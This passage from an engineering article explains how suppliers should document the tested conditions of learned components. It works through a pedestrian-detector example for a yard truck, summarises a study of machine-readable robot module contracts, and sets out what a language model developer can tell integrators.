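- Covered: the supplier has run enough tests in the same conditions, and the truck meets the assumptions behind them.
- Test first: the supplier has run too few tests, or the record has no entry.
- Not permitted: the supplier already knows that the component fails in these conditions, or the truck breaks a requirement.

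Here, "enough" means roughly 3,000 tests without a miss, for a failure limit of about 0.001. The details below are again invented.

| Line | Detector's record | Truck as planned | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Release 2.3, 16-bit weights | Release 2.3, 8-bit weights | Test first |
| Correct output | Finds people on foot, ignores people in vehicles | Must also stop for forklift drivers about to climb down | Not permitted near forklifts |
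| Camera and preprocessing | Supplier's camera and software | The same | Covered |
| Camera height | 1 m in every test | 2.5 m | Test first |
| Distance | Discards detections beyond 6 m | Needs 10.1 m to stop from 25 km/h | Not permitted |
| Speed | 5 km/h in every test | 25 km/h | Test first |
| Daylight | 2,940 clean tests, 300 of them in rain | 60% of work | Covered, but only for the tested version, height and speed |
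| Night, lit, dry | 57 clean tests | 15% of work | Test first |
| Night, lit, rain | No tests | 5% of work | Test first |
| Night, unlit | 3 clean tests, all dry | 20% of work | Test first |
| Known failure | Missed 11 of 20 people with low sun in the lens | One lane faces the morning sun | Not permitted in that lane in the morning |
| Base rate and threshold | Person in 1 image in 10, alarm on 1% of empty images | Person in 1 image in 1,000, brakes hard on each alarm | Test first |
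| Host system | Brakes act within 0.3 s, at 3 m/s² or better | 0.3 s, and 3 m/s² with a load | Covered |
| Users | A supervisor can stop the vehicle | No supervisor on the night shift | Not permitted at night |
| Outside the limits | Sends "unavailable", and the vehicle must stop | Software reads only the list of detections | Not permitted |
| Required monitors | Light and blur checks, tested at 1 m | Same checks at 2.5 m | Test first |
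| End of validity | Any change of weights, camera or preprocessing | Installs updates automatically | Not permitted |

The strictest line determines the overall decision, so the integrator can't use the detector as planned. It also can't add up the lines marked "covered", because the daylight results apply only to the 16-bit model at 5 km/h with the camera at 1 m. Treating the lines as independent would repeat the mistake of using separate ranges.

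A more modest plan might still allow much of the work. Suppose the integrator limits the truck to 15 km/h and to daylight, mounts the camera at 1 m, installs a computer that can run the 16-bit weights and keeps the truck away from forklifts. The integrator also closes the lane facing the sun in the morning, makes the truck stop when the detector is unavailable and turns off automatic updates. At 15 km/h the truck stops within 4.1 m, so the 6 m limit is no longer a problem. A supervisor has to be present during the day.

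The integrator would still have to test whether motion blur at 15 km/h makes people harder to find, whether the truck's bodywork blocks the lower camera, and how often false alarms stop the truck. Staging 3,000 new daytime encounters at five minutes each would take 250 hours. The integrator could avoid the speed tests by limiting the truck to 5 km/h, but this might be too slow for the yard.

The integrator might also try to reduce false alarms by making the truck brake only after alarms in two consecutive images. At ten images per second, this adds 0.1 seconds, which takes the delay over the 0.3-second limit. The supplier would have to agree to the change, but there is a good argument for it, because at 15 km/h the truck would travel only 0.4 m further and still stop within 6 m. The new rule could also delay braking further for people the detector finds only intermittently, so the integrator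 has to test it on images of people as well as on empty images.

### Records that software can check

A computer can do part of this comparison. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, designed a machine-readable contract for modules that engineers combine into robots. It has six parts:

- the data a module exchanges, with units and coordinate systems
- the conditions for its behaviour
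- the sensors, computing power and other resources it needs
- its permissions
- how it recovers from failure
- its version and dependencies

Each module's contract is a text file that people and programs can read. The file for a navigation module, for example, requires a localisation confidence of at least 0.90 and exclusive control of the robot's base. Before the robot runs, a program compares the files with each other and with the robot, then accepts the combination, accepts it with conditions, rejects it, or marks it for migration or review.

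Qin and colleagues tested whether these contracts could predict integration bugs that other people had already documented in systems built on ROS, a widely used framework for robot software. They finalized the checking program in advance and reconstructed the contracts from the modules' published interfaces.

| | ROS 1 | ROS 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs in the test | 32 | 16 |
| Predicted by the contracts | 31% | 62% |
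| Predicted by the best existing check | 6% | 19% |

Some parts of the contract were more useful than others. Resource entries predicted two of four ROS 2 resource conflicts, while the existing checks predicted none. In a simulation of one such conflict, a robot moved 0.37 to 0.77 m in four seconds when one program controlled it, but only 0.02 to 0.08 m when a second program also sent commands. Version entries predicted 11 of 25 bugs across both systems by identifying specific interface changes, such as a renamed data channel. Behaviour entries predicted three of six ROS 2 bugs, but ROS 2 already catches those three. Recovery entries predicted neither of the two recovery bugs, and the collection contained no permission bugs.

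The main weakness is that Qin and colleagues knew about the bugs when they reconstructed the contracts. As a check, an automated agent without access to the bug reports rederived the relevant entries for every successful prediction. The three resulting corrections reduced the ROS 2 result from 71% to 62%. The program raised no false alarms on 16 artificially repaired combinations, but it wrongly flagged one of six real repairs.

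These bugs concern how modules fit together, and the contracts do not certify that a module computes correct results. A similar program could have compared the truck's camera height with the heights in the detector's tests, but only if someone had entered the truck's height. For learned components, a program that checked the number of tests for every planned combination of conditions and listed those with too few would also be useful.

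Writing the file can be quick. One co-author who had not helped design the checking program completed a contract for a grasping module in 24 minutes, though this was a single session. Collecting the evidence for the detector's record takes much longer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could draft such specifications and look for missing assumptions, but somebody would have to check the drafts against the system's behaviour.

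### Trade secrets and length

Most of the eleven fields describe tests and conditions of use, so a supplier concerned about trade secrets can complete them without publishing its weights or training method. Stewart and colleagues prepared their second datasheet with the commercial sensor's maker and took its intellectual property into account. If test images are confidential, the supplier can publish the counts and let an independent assessor inspect the images. A list of known failures could help an attacker, so the supplier may want to share it only under a confidentiality agreement, but the integrator still needs the complete list.

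A complete record can also be too long to read. The Ariane 5 inquiry found that the volume of documents had helped to hide an important assumption. It makes sense to put the function, the limits, the known failures and the events that end validity on the first page, and the remaining fields in the few pages after it. Hundreds of rows of test counts can go in a file for software to search.

The interface document should give a short reason for each limit. Shaw warns that designers often keep the reasons for their decisions in their heads, and that documentation quickly becomes obsolete. If the detector discards detections beyond 6 m only to save computing time, the integrator could ask the supplier to raise the limit and test the result. If the limit exists because distant people occupy too few pixels, the truck may need another camera.

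### What a general-purpose model's supplier can state

The developer of a general-purpose language model can complete part of the record but has to leave the rest to each integrator:

| Field | Developer can state | Integrator has to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version and configuration | Model version and default settings | Its own prompts, tools and memory |
| Correct output | How it scored each published test | What counts as a good answer in its product |
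| Operating conditions | Languages, document lengths and tools tested | The mix of requests it expects |
| Test results | Scores with the harness and reasoning effort used | Results from repeated runs on its own requests |
| Host system and users | Assumptions for a few common uses, such as human review of code | Evidence that the reviews take place |
| Events that end validity | Updates and retirement dates | Changes to its own harness |

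The developer can also list known failures, but it can't give a base rate that applies to every product. A bank's assistant and a school's assistant will receive harmful or confusing requests at different rates, so each integrator has to estimate its own.

The document should also record which combinations of conditions were tested. Suppose the developer tests long contracts in English and short questions in Polish. It can truthfully list both languages and both lengths, but it has no evidence about long Polish contracts. Many conditions for language models also lack natural units. Light can be measured in lux, but there is no comparable unit for how unusual a legal question is. The developer could publish sample requests from each test so that integrators can compare them with their own.

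Shaw argues that claims about the results of generative AI can only be probabilistic. Zheng and colleagues likewise treat a learned component's interface specification as a statement of assumptions and expected properties that guarantees nothing by itself. They recommend checking a model's outputs independently wherever correctness can be specified.

An integrator needs less information from the developer about failures that the rest of the system can prevent. Suppose a company uses a language model to write database queries. If the model's account has read-only access, its queries can't delete records, even if the developer has published no tests of this risk. But a query can run without errors and still return the wrong customers, so the company has to test the model on questions whose answers the company already knows.
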